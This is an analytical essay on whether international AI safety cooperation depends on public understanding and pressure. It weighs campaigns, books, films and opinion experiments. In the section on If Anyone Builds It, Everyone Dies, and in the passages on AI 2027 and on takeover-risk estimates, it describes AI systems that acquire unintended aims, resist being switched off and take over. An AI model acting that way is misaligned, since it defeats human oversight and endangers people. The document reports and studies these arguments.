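# Does international cooperation on AI safety depend on public understanding and pressure?

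## The claim and what would show it true or false

International cooperation on AI safety is the work that governments and AI companies in different countries do together to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It ranges from a conversation between two presidents to, in principle, a treaty with inspectors. Competition makes it difficult, because companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems, and each government fears that slowing its own companies would let the other country pull ahead. By December 2026, governments had held several AI summits, and the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but no treaty limited the capabilities of the AI systems a country could build.

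Many campaigners believe governments will go further only once the public understands the stakes and demands action. One is Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology. He told a podcast in March 2026 that to bring about change, "you have to create global public pressure", as quoted in Netflix Junkie's *The Next 'Social Dilemma'?* (2026). He was talking about *The AI Doc*, a documentary on AI, which he hoped would repeat the effect of *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 film about social media. He thinks the earlier film built public pressure that helped bring about bans on social media for children under 16.

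The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, made the more cautious claim that "public support often precedes political action". Its examples were marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance, which won majorities in US polls years before politicians began turning them into bills.

All of these examples are domestic. A country can keep children off social media or legalise marijuana without a rival's consent, but an agreement on AI needs at least one other government to agree. Even if Harris and the Center for AI Policy are right about their examples, they need separate evidence that the same is true of international agreements.

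ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks), makes the international claim directly. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that awareness of the risk of human extinction must be "pervasive throughout society" before a ban is possible. They reason that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, which officials will accept only if the demand seems to come from many places at once. They expect governments to ignore a demand that comes only from a small faction.

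### Rival explanations

Some people think experts and officials start cooperation instead, and work out its terms before most voters have heard of the subject. The events of September 2026 fit this view fairly well. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that US officials announced plans for an AI incident line before President Donald Trump and China's President Xi Jinping met.

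Another view is that states cooperate out of self-interest, whatever their publics think. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave reasons of this kind in November 2026, when he said that the US and China would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Another view is that countries will cooperate only after an accident. Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks durable AI governance may emerge only in a crisis, "when the political costs of inaction clearly exceed the costs of coordination".

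These explanations overlap, which makes them hard to test against each other. An accident might frighten voters, who then press their governments, or it might frighten ministers directly. Only the first involves public pressure, but Chatham House's "political costs" could refer to either. Telling them apart requires knowing who acted first and what officials feared when they acted.

### Understanding, concern, salience and pressure

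Campaigners often use "awareness" for several different things. A dangerous crossing outside a primary school shows how they differ.

- Public understanding is what people correctly know about how AI works, who builds it and what could go wrong. At the crossing, it is knowing that the green light lasts eight seconds, that small children need twelve, and that the council sets the timing.
- Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. A survey at the school gate would measure it.
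- Salience is how much an issue weighs with people against other issues, for instance when they vote. Parents may be very worried about the crossing and still choose their councillor on rents.
- Public pressure is concern turned into a cost for decision makers, through votes, protest, boycotts or organised lobbying. It begins when parents block the road for a morning or back a rival candidate.

Any of these can occur without the others. Parents who wrongly blame speeding drivers may get a speed camera installed, but the light will still change after eight seconds. Almost every family in town can be worried without any councillor feeling pressure to act, and ten well-organised parents can get the light's timing changed even if everyone else is indifferent. A poll that finds most people worried about AI therefore measures concern, but not what people know, how they will vote or whether any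 politician has reason to care.

Miotti and colleagues similarly distinguish understanding from concern. They think a vague dislike of AI is not enough and sometimes does harm, because governments can respond with half-measures. Humans in Control (2026), a US grassroots group, aims for salience. It wants AI safeguards to be a meaningful issue in the 2028 election, and its long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

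### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

"Cooperation depends on public pressure" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence against it.

The claim can mean that public pressure is necessary for cooperation, in which case one clear example of cooperation without pressure would refute it. Such an example is hard to find because pressure can work before anyone protests. Miotti and colleagues point out that polls and public discussion influence governments partly by changing what politicians expect at the next election. The absence of protests is therefore weak evidence that a government felt no pressure. Diaries, memoirs and minutes are better evidence, since they may show what officials thought they stood to lose. But if any imaginable voter reaction counts as pressure, no case could refute the claim, so the definition of pressure needs a limit.

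The claim can also mean that pressure is sufficient, so that enough of it will produce an agreement. Strong pressure with no agreement would refute this, but the claim needs a time limit before anyone can test it, because a defender can always reply that the agreement is still coming. In two of the Center for AI Policy's own examples, polls found majorities for term limits for members of Congress and for universal health insurance, yet the United States still has neither. Those polls are evidence of support rather than of pressure, however, and the Center says that turning opinion into political demands takes time and effort.

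The weakest reading is that pressure merely helps, by making cooperation likelier or stronger. In symbols, with other things equal:

P(cooperation | pressure) > P(cooperation | no pressure)

Because the claim is about probabilities, refuting it would take a comparison of many cases, or an experiment, rather than a single case. The evidence would have to show that pressure made no difference or made agreement less likely, for example because voters were demanding that their country win the race. The "other things equal" condition matters a great deal. If an accident alarmed the public and the defence ministry in the same week, and a treaty followed, pressure and cooperation would rise together even if the ministry ignored public opinion.

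The campaigners make claims of different strengths. Miotti and colleagues hold that pervasive awareness is necessary. They put their campaign's chance of winning a ban at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with one of around $500 million. Those odds combine two uncertainties, whether the money would buy awareness and whether awareness would bring a ban. Harris's "have to" also suggests necessity, but the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"* has Harris making the weaker claim that a film can help. Harris said there that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, "wasn't the magic bullet" and offered it as an example of how a film can nudge the world in another direction. The Center for AI Policy's "often precedes" is weaker still, since one thing can come before another without causing it.

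### A ladder of cooperation

"Cooperation", like "awareness", can mean many things, so it helps to rank its forms roughly from least to most demanding.

1. A meeting. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Meeting and talking, with or without a result, is also known as convening.
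2. A joint statement. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union put their names to the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do serious harm and placed no legal duty on anyone.
3. A standing channel. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the news from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.
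4. A company pledge. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers transparency, safety and security. Chatham House describes the code as contested, non-binding and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.
5. A binding agreement with checks, meaning a commitment that states are legally obliged to keep and that others can verify. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. For advanced AI there are only drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

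The order is only approximate. A company pledge restrains companies but not governments, so it is not simply a stronger version of a channel between governments.

The claim that cooperation depends on public pressure may be true of some forms of cooperation but not others. A meeting takes a president a few days and can bring prestige, so leaders probably don't meet only when voters force them to. A standing channel also requires little commitment. Trump agreed to one in September 2026 while saying, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. If that channel came about without public pressure, it would refute the claim that all cooperation needs pressure. It would not refute ControlAI's claim, which concerns a ban and rests on how much countries would have to give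 up under one. Well-attended summits would not show that a treaty is getting closer, either.

Some estimates suggest that the risk from AI differs a lot between the rungs. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites tentative figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world roughly like today's, where perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and at about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. These are one researcher's guesses, but they explain why campaigners who accept similar figures care so much about the top rung.

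### The causal chain

Put together, the campaigners' theory is a chain with four links:

information → concern → pressure → government position → agreement

Books, films, warnings and partnerships inform people, some of whom become concerned. Concern that is salient and organised puts pressure on politicians. Governments change their positions and then reach agreements with one another. If each link in this chain held 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% figure is invented, but the result is a reason to examine each link separately.

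The chain also clarifies the three versions of the claim. If public pressure is necessary, states can't reach cooperation without it. If it is sufficient, the last two steps in the chain must always follow once there is pressure. If it only helps, pressure must make cooperation at least somewhat more likely.

Briefing lawmakers directly is at least one possible way to advance cooperation without public pressure, and ControlAI does this. By March 2026 its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), and more than 110 UK lawmakers had backed its campaign. A briefing may convince a lawmaker who has felt no pressure from the public. But the same report also counts more than 160,000 messages from constituents to US and UK lawmakers, which are a form of public pressure. When a parliament debates superintelligence after both the briefings and the messages,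 it is hard to tell which mattered.

Learning about AI's harms also may not make people willing to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. This casts some doubt on ControlAI's strategy of campaigning on extinction alone, although willingness to act after one reading is weak evidence of what years of repetition might do.

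A government under public pressure may satisfy its voters with a national law and not pursue an international agreement. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. An agreement also needs other governments, some of which do not face competitive elections. Miotti and colleagues would concentrate on the G7 group of rich democracies because it includes the most powerful countries that they are confident democratic influence can move. China is not a member, but they expect a coalition to win over reluctant states with a costly mix of rewards and penalties. However, Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Even if every American voter supported a treaty, the president would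 still have to resolve that issue with China.

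## Books and written arguments

A book can put pressure on a government in two ways. The direct way is through its readers, who become worried, tell their friends, write to their representatives or join a campaign. This has limited reach because few people read any one book. If a book about AI sold 200,000 copies in the United States, it would be a great success for serious non-fiction, but would still have sold fewer than one copy for every thousand adults.

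A book's argument can reach millions of people who never read it, through reviewers, broadcasters and officials who pass it on. This indirect influence makes the effect of public pressure harder to identify. If a broadcaster repeats the argument on air and viewers call their senators, the book has created public pressure. But a senator's adviser might instead read the book and change the senator's mind. The book would then have affected policy without public pressure, which would support the rival view that experts and officials start cooperation.

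### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system will aim at.
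2. Training rewards behaviour, so a system can behave well in training and still end up with aims its makers never wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar carries energy. People then invented sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with aims of its own would have uses for the energy and materials people live on, and a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.
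4. People would lose that contest and would not get a second try.

According to *AI Ethics*, a summary from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, the argument rests on the authors' belief that nobody really knows how to align an advanced AI's actions with human interests. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical review by El Louadi (2025), traces the reasoning to the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A reader who rejects any step in this reasoning can reject its conclusion.

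The conclusion applies to any builder in any country, so the book proposes a worldwide halt. Governments would put advanced AI chips under international monitoring, and nobody could keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unmonitored. Governments would enforce the halt, using force if necessary. Two months later, MIRI researchers published the draft treaty described earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which governments could introduce in stages. They admit that it would give up some benefits of AI, end the US lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. A politician who accepts the book's argument still has to defend those drawbacks to voters.

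The book became a bestseller. A reader's comment on *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put it seventh among print and electronic non-fiction and eighth among hardbacks. But the ranking is weak evidence of how many minds the book changed, because many buyers presumably agreed with it already. Before publication, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used a blog post named after the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to pass on the authors' request that people order early to improve the book's chances of making the lists. MIRI (2026) later told its supporters that without their help the book might never have made the New York Times list.

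The endorsements are better evidence about the indirect route. MIRI's page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Jon Wolfsthal, who advised President Barack Obama on nuclear security, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Bayesian Investor's *Waking Up to AGI* (2025) quotes a claim that about seven national security professionals were asked for comment and five gave strong praise. The group is small, and whoever approached them presumably chose people likely to be sympathetic. Those who praised the book also did not always agree with it. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but still thought its proposals deserved serious consideration.

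MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that Soares also joined a panel debate hosted by the astrophysicist and broadcaster Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by declaring support for a treaty banning superintelligence. Tyson has a very large audience, but his declaration doesn't show how many of them changed their minds.

The clearest case of the book influencing a politician is Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California who held it up at a congressional hearing and recommended it. Sherman then proposed a bill, and his office's press release, *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, cites the book's title as a summary of the risk and credits Soares with advising on the bill. This is good evidence of influence, but Sherman accepted the book's account of the risk without its demand for a halt to AI development, and the press release calls any future pause unlikely. The influence also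 came partly through direct contact between an author and a lawmaker, and there is no sign that voters had demanded the bill.

While raising funds, MIRI (2025) reported that other members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. It added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

Senator Bernie Sanders came much closer to the book's remedy in September 2026, when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. His office says the bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill clearly resembles the book's proposal, but that does not prove the book influenced him. Axios noted that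 AI companies were releasing models they admitted they might not be able to control, which could have been reason enough for him to propose a ban.

### AI 2027 and Silent Spring

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the online scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional US company month by month as its AI systems take over AI research and the United States races China. In one of its two endings, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, the leading company slows down and humanity survives.

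In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The paper had reached the top of the US government without much help from voters, but Vance worried as much about losing the AI race as about the race itself. A vivid account of a race can make an official want either to reach an agreement or to win. We can't tell from Vance's answer alone which effect the paper had, since he may have held the same view before reading it.

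*Silent Spring*, the biologist Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on the careless use of pesticides such as DDT, is the best comparison among books with a well-documented effect on policy. The New Yorker printed long extracts that June. In August, a month before the book came out, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether the government would look into the dangers of pesticides. Kennedy said that it already was, and mentioned Carson's book. CBS broadcast a documentary on Carson's argument in April 1963, and in May Kennedy's science advisers published a report that credited *Silent Spring* with making people aware that pesticides were toxic.

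The book had its effect by both routes. The magazine and the television network carried its argument to people who had not bought it, and the president answered a journalist where voters could hear. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. By then other things had also caused alarm, including a huge oil spill off California in 1969, so the book deserves less credit for the ban than for the 1963 report.

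International agreement took much longer. Countries adopted the Stockholm Convention, a treaty that restricts DDT and other long-lasting pollutants, in 2001, 39 years after *Silent Spring*. The treaty still lets countries use DDT against disease-carrying insects. Carson's book therefore supports the claim that a book can change national policy quickly, but is much weaker evidence that one can bring about a treaty.

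### Experiments on written warnings

Sales and endorsements can't show whether reading a book or argument changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers have to question the same people before and after they read it, or compare readers with people who didn't read it.

The closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a survey from a Harvard event about it in March 2026, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections, and audience questions. They matched the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to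 70%.

That makes the change look larger than it was. People answered by choosing a range, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, and the average rose by only about six percentage points. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people who have just heard a talk may feel they ought to agree with it.

The study is more useful for showing who comes to hear such an argument. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. Newcomers to the argument seem easiest to persuade, but few of them came. Only one person had heard nothing about it before. Among the 15 who had heard a little, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

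Other experiments recruited people who had not chosen to hear about AI. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, showed news articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch adults. *Paper Summary*, a post about the experiment, reports that the participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles. Everyone saw a warning, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the rise came from answering the same question twice.

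The Observatory has also tracked awareness among Americans without giving them anything to read. It asks people (300 in its latest survey) to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century, and counts those who mention AI. The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out a few months before the December 2025 survey and may have contributed to that increase, but so may anything else that happened in the twenty months after April 2024. The Observatory thinks faster AI progress and incidents with rogue AI systems over the summer may explain the latest rise, which would fit the view that events influence people more than arguments do.

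*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a better-controlled experiment by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk at 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of people who read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

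All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, though the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. Its readers were also more likely to think that regulation would work. This matters for treaty campaigns because a reader who is terrified but thinks no treaty could work has little reason to demand one. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so her results need repeating.

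*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about harm from AI raised their concern, but stories about individual victims raised it more than statistics did. This is a difficulty for anyone writing about extinction, which has no individual victims yet.

Some critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about catastrophe, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but their worry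 about present harms stayed high. Hoes said in the University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

The finding is about individuals, who can worry about two things at once. A parliamentary committee with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not settle how institutions set their agendas and spend their money.

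None of these studies shows how long the effects last. Georgiadis did not measure it, and Kestin and Soares asked their questions again on the same evening. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reports follow-ups to two studies in which conversations with ChatGPT made people less sceptical about climate change. In one, about 36% of the effect remained after a month, and in the other, none remained after two weeks. If the effects of written warnings about AI fade as fast, a campaign would need to repeat the warnings constantly or turn concern into something durable, such as membership of an organisation.

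### Extinction or concrete harms

Even lasting concern creates pressure only when people act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction do little to make people act, for three reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. And they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

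Trippenbach and colleagues showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four short messages, drawn at random from a pool of 18. People picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method is limited because it ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than going to a protest. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

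Extinction also came last in the British trial by Social Change Lab mentioned earlier, this time among 11 arguments. The Lab's own account in Waging Nonviolence, *The data center fight is going global* (2026), says that environmental damage did most to make people willing to act, and that job losses ranked much lower. Extinction was therefore the weakest theme in both studies, but their results on jobs differed, perhaps because they questioned people in different countries and measured different things. Anger was the emotion most closely linked to action in the British trial, ahead of fear or anxiety. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports another finding from the Lab, that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, so the issue that frightens people most may differ from the one that makes them most willing to act.

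Campaigns against environmental harm have the advantage of a local target, because someone has to approve each new data centre and residents can press that person to refuse. Waging Nonviolence describes how Meta planned an enormous data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. Residents petitioned and protested, and opponents of the project won a majority on the council. Meta gave up the plan in 2022, and the Netherlands later limited the largest data centres to two sites.

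The Zeewolde campaign was effective public pressure, but it produced only a national planning rule, and Meta remained free to build elsewhere. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that anger about everyday harms will make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for wider safeguards. They may be right, but neither their survey nor the Zeewolde campaign tests whether people who are first concerned about jobs or water later support limits on the most advanced AI.

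Campaigners who prefer to talk about extinction doubt that everyday complaints about AI will build support for strong measures. Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI think that a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures. A voter who objects to AI because of electricity prices will probably be satisfied once prices fall. It is also arguably dishonest for a campaigner who thinks AI will probably kill everyone to talk only about water bills, because that hides the main reason for campaigning.

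Defenders of plain speaking also think it works better. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes MIRI as betting that the public is tired of cautious, carefully tested messages and might turn against AI if someone made the case clearly. The page *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* on the book's website quotes praise from former national security officials, including R. P. Eddy, who urges readers to "demand the guardrails".

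Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides cite different audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on ordinary Americans, so their results are relevant to the direct route, and messages about extinction did badly. The book's defenders point largely to officials and experts, who matter for the indirect route and may respond differently to the same words. A campaign could use both kinds of message, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that worrying about extinction need not make people worry less about other harms. But if a treaty needs mass pressure, praise from a few former officials can't make up for weak results with everyone else.

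The experiments also did not include a question about a treaty. Kestin and Soares asked whether the risk should be a global priority, Johanna asked about a US agency and a six-month pause, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act. A better test would be to warn some people about extinction and others about jobs, then ask both groups a month later whether they would support an international ban on superintelligence that would end their own country's lead.

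## Films

A film can reach far more people than a book, and reach them all on the same evening. AI campaigners who hope for such a film usually point to *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war that ABC broadcast in the United States on 20 November 1983. Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology with Tristan Harris, said in the center's interview with the producers of *The AI Doc* that the two of them had long wanted "a Day After for AI". They say that more than 100 million people watched the film, which is about right. They also say that it changed President Ronald Reagan's thinking about nuclear war, and that he signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987, but the evidence that the film influenced him is much weaker.

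### The Day After and its viewers

The film follows people in Kansas and Missouri, including a doctor, a farming family and an airman, through a nuclear attack and its aftermath. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted it on television rather than in cinemas because he did not want to "preach to the converted". People who buy a ticket for a film about nuclear war are probably already worried about it, like the audience at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event.

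Meyer's *The Day After* reached the audience he wanted. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, puts it at about 100 million, more than half of American adults. Of the homes watching television at that hour, 62% had the film on. Much of the publicity came from controversy. The conservative preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal time on ABC for supporters of nuclear deterrence, and newspapers covered the argument extensively for weeks. David Craig, who wrote a book crediting the film with helping to end the Cold War, told GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that fiction also drew more viewers than news programmes about the arms race.

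Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons prepared for the film by organising viewing parties, printing discussion guides and training members to give interviews. One group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, put its members on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. But ABC refused to run an advertisement for another group's telephone line during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

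The government had better access to the audience. As soon as the film ended, ABC showed a live discussion hosted by the journalist Ted Koppel, who first interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz. Shultz said that nuclear war was unacceptable and that US policy had been based on this for decades. The panel that followed included the astronomer Carl Sagan and former officials such as Henry Kissinger, who called the film simple-minded. Within minutes, therefore, viewers heard that the film was a reason to support Reagan's existing policies.

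*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) studied the effect of *The Day After* through random national telephone surveys, conducted before and after the film on the night of the broadcast. It also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups. The film did not transform views about weapons or nuclear war, or set off a new protest movement. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, possibly from the same research, in which support for a nuclear freeze did not change. Support had little room to grow, since polls in 1982 had already found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour.

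Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, got a different result by asking different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to respondents, and they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, but they felt less able to make a difference. They also thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and fewer of them wanted to survive one.

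Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak took this as a sign that the publicity had its own effect, which is plausible after weeks of argument in the press. The changes among non-viewers also make the film's effect harder to isolate, because everyone in the survey had access to that month's news, including the arrival of new American missiles in West Germany.

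The two studies are compatible. A person can think about nuclear war more often and intend to do something about it while holding the same view of defence policy as before. In the campaigners' chain, the film seems to have raised salience without producing much new pressure. The loss of confidence may partly explain this, because people who feel powerless have little reason to write to a senator. Overpeck found that the film drew some Americans into marches and nuclear freeze groups, but he stressed that the movement was already large and was using the film for its own ends.

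### Did it change Reagan?

The film owes much of its reputation to President Reagan, who watched a tape on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public could see it. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023), which draws on Craig's book, credits the film with helping to shift US Cold War strategy.

Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* reproduces Reagan's diary entry on the film, which he found "very effective" and said "left me greatly depressed". Raskin quoted the second remark, then quoted Reagan as resolving to do everything possible to prevent nuclear war. But Reagan resolved "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". By a deterrent he meant an arsenal strong enough to discourage a Soviet attack, which he was already building. Raskin's version leaves out the deterrent, so Reagan sounds as if he had changed his mind when he was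 defending his existing policy.

Raskin also said that, according to Reagan's memoir, the film had stopped Reagan from believing the United States could win a nuclear war. Reagan had already rejected that idea publicly in an April 1982 radio address, when he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

Reagan had already proposed the main idea behind the 1987 treaty in November 1981, when he offered to cancel the new American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own missiles of that kind. He still deployed the new missiles after seeing the film. The first reached West Germany within days of the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks, and the two governments didn't resume negotiations for more than a year.

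Overpeck, drawing on the memoir, connects the film with a decision to speed up research into the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield that Reagan had announced in March 1983. If the film did contribute to that decision, it may have made agreement harder, because Soviet leaders saw the shield as a threat and a 1986 summit broke down over it.

The best evidence that Reagan changed is a speech he gave in January 1984, in which he spoke much more warmly about dialogue with the Soviet Union. But several other things had happened the previous autumn. The Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. Reagan had also attended a Pentagon briefing on the plans for nuclear war, and he wrote in his memoir that the briefing resembled the film in several ways. Perhaps the film made the briefing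 more vivid, but nobody can say how he would have reacted to one without the other.

Even a large effect on Reagan would be poor evidence for the power of public pressure. He saw the film privately, before voters had reacted to it, and when they did react he became more popular. Such an effect would support the rival view that cooperation starts with leaders and officials. Meyer said in 2010 that the well-known story of Reagan sending him a telegram crediting the film with the treaty was a myth.

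### Knowing that everyone else has seen it

Harris hopes a film can create common knowledge, which the surveys of *The Day After* did not measure. Common knowledge is a state in which everyone knows a thing, knows that others know it, and so on. Harris told the producers of *The AI Doc* that they were creating it. He said that at present, someone who worries about AI may feel alone after talking to relatives who only discuss how useful it is.

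Watching a film together could turn concern into pressure without making anyone more concerned. Suppose 1,000 people in a town are worried about AI, and each would join a protest if at least 200 others did. If they all think their neighbours don't care, nobody will protest. A leaflet through every door won't necessarily help, because nobody knows who else has read it. If the whole town watches a film in the main square, everyone can see the crowd and see that the others see it too, so all 1,000 might then join a protest.

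The political scientist Michael Chwe found that companies selling products that people want partly because others use them, such as computers and beer, pay more per viewer to advertise on the most popular programmes. They seem to be buying each viewer's knowledge that millions of others are watching too.

*The Day After* clearly created common knowledge that people had seen it, but not of what they wanted done. Overpeck describes two families whom a television news programme followed, the Bartons, who favoured disarmament, and the Levys, who opposed it. Both thought the film supported disarmament, but the Bartons called it a slap in the face for complacent people, while the Levys called it propaganda. A viewer who knew that half the country had watched still didn't know how many agreed with the Bartons. In the town example, people who saw the crowd but expected most of it to side with the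 Levys would stay at home.

Streaming makes even the simpler kind of common knowledge harder to create. Seitz (2026) reports in *'The One About Matthew Perry' Debuts Atop Netflix TV List* that the top programme on Netflix's English-language television list had 9.5 million views in its first week, less than a tenth of the audience *The Day After* drew in one night. Netflix calculates views from worldwide viewing time, so those viewers were also spread across many countries.

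News coverage can partly make up for this. In 2025 *Adolescence*, a British Netflix drama about a 13-year-old boy who kills a girl from his school, dominated discussion in Britain for weeks. Prime Minister Keir Starmer spoke about it in Parliament and invited its makers to Downing Street. People watched on different evenings, but everyone who followed the news knew that others were watching. *The Social Dilemma*, the film whose success Harris wants to repeat, was also on Netflix. A streaming film can become a shared event, but this depends on journalists and politicians drawing attention to it.

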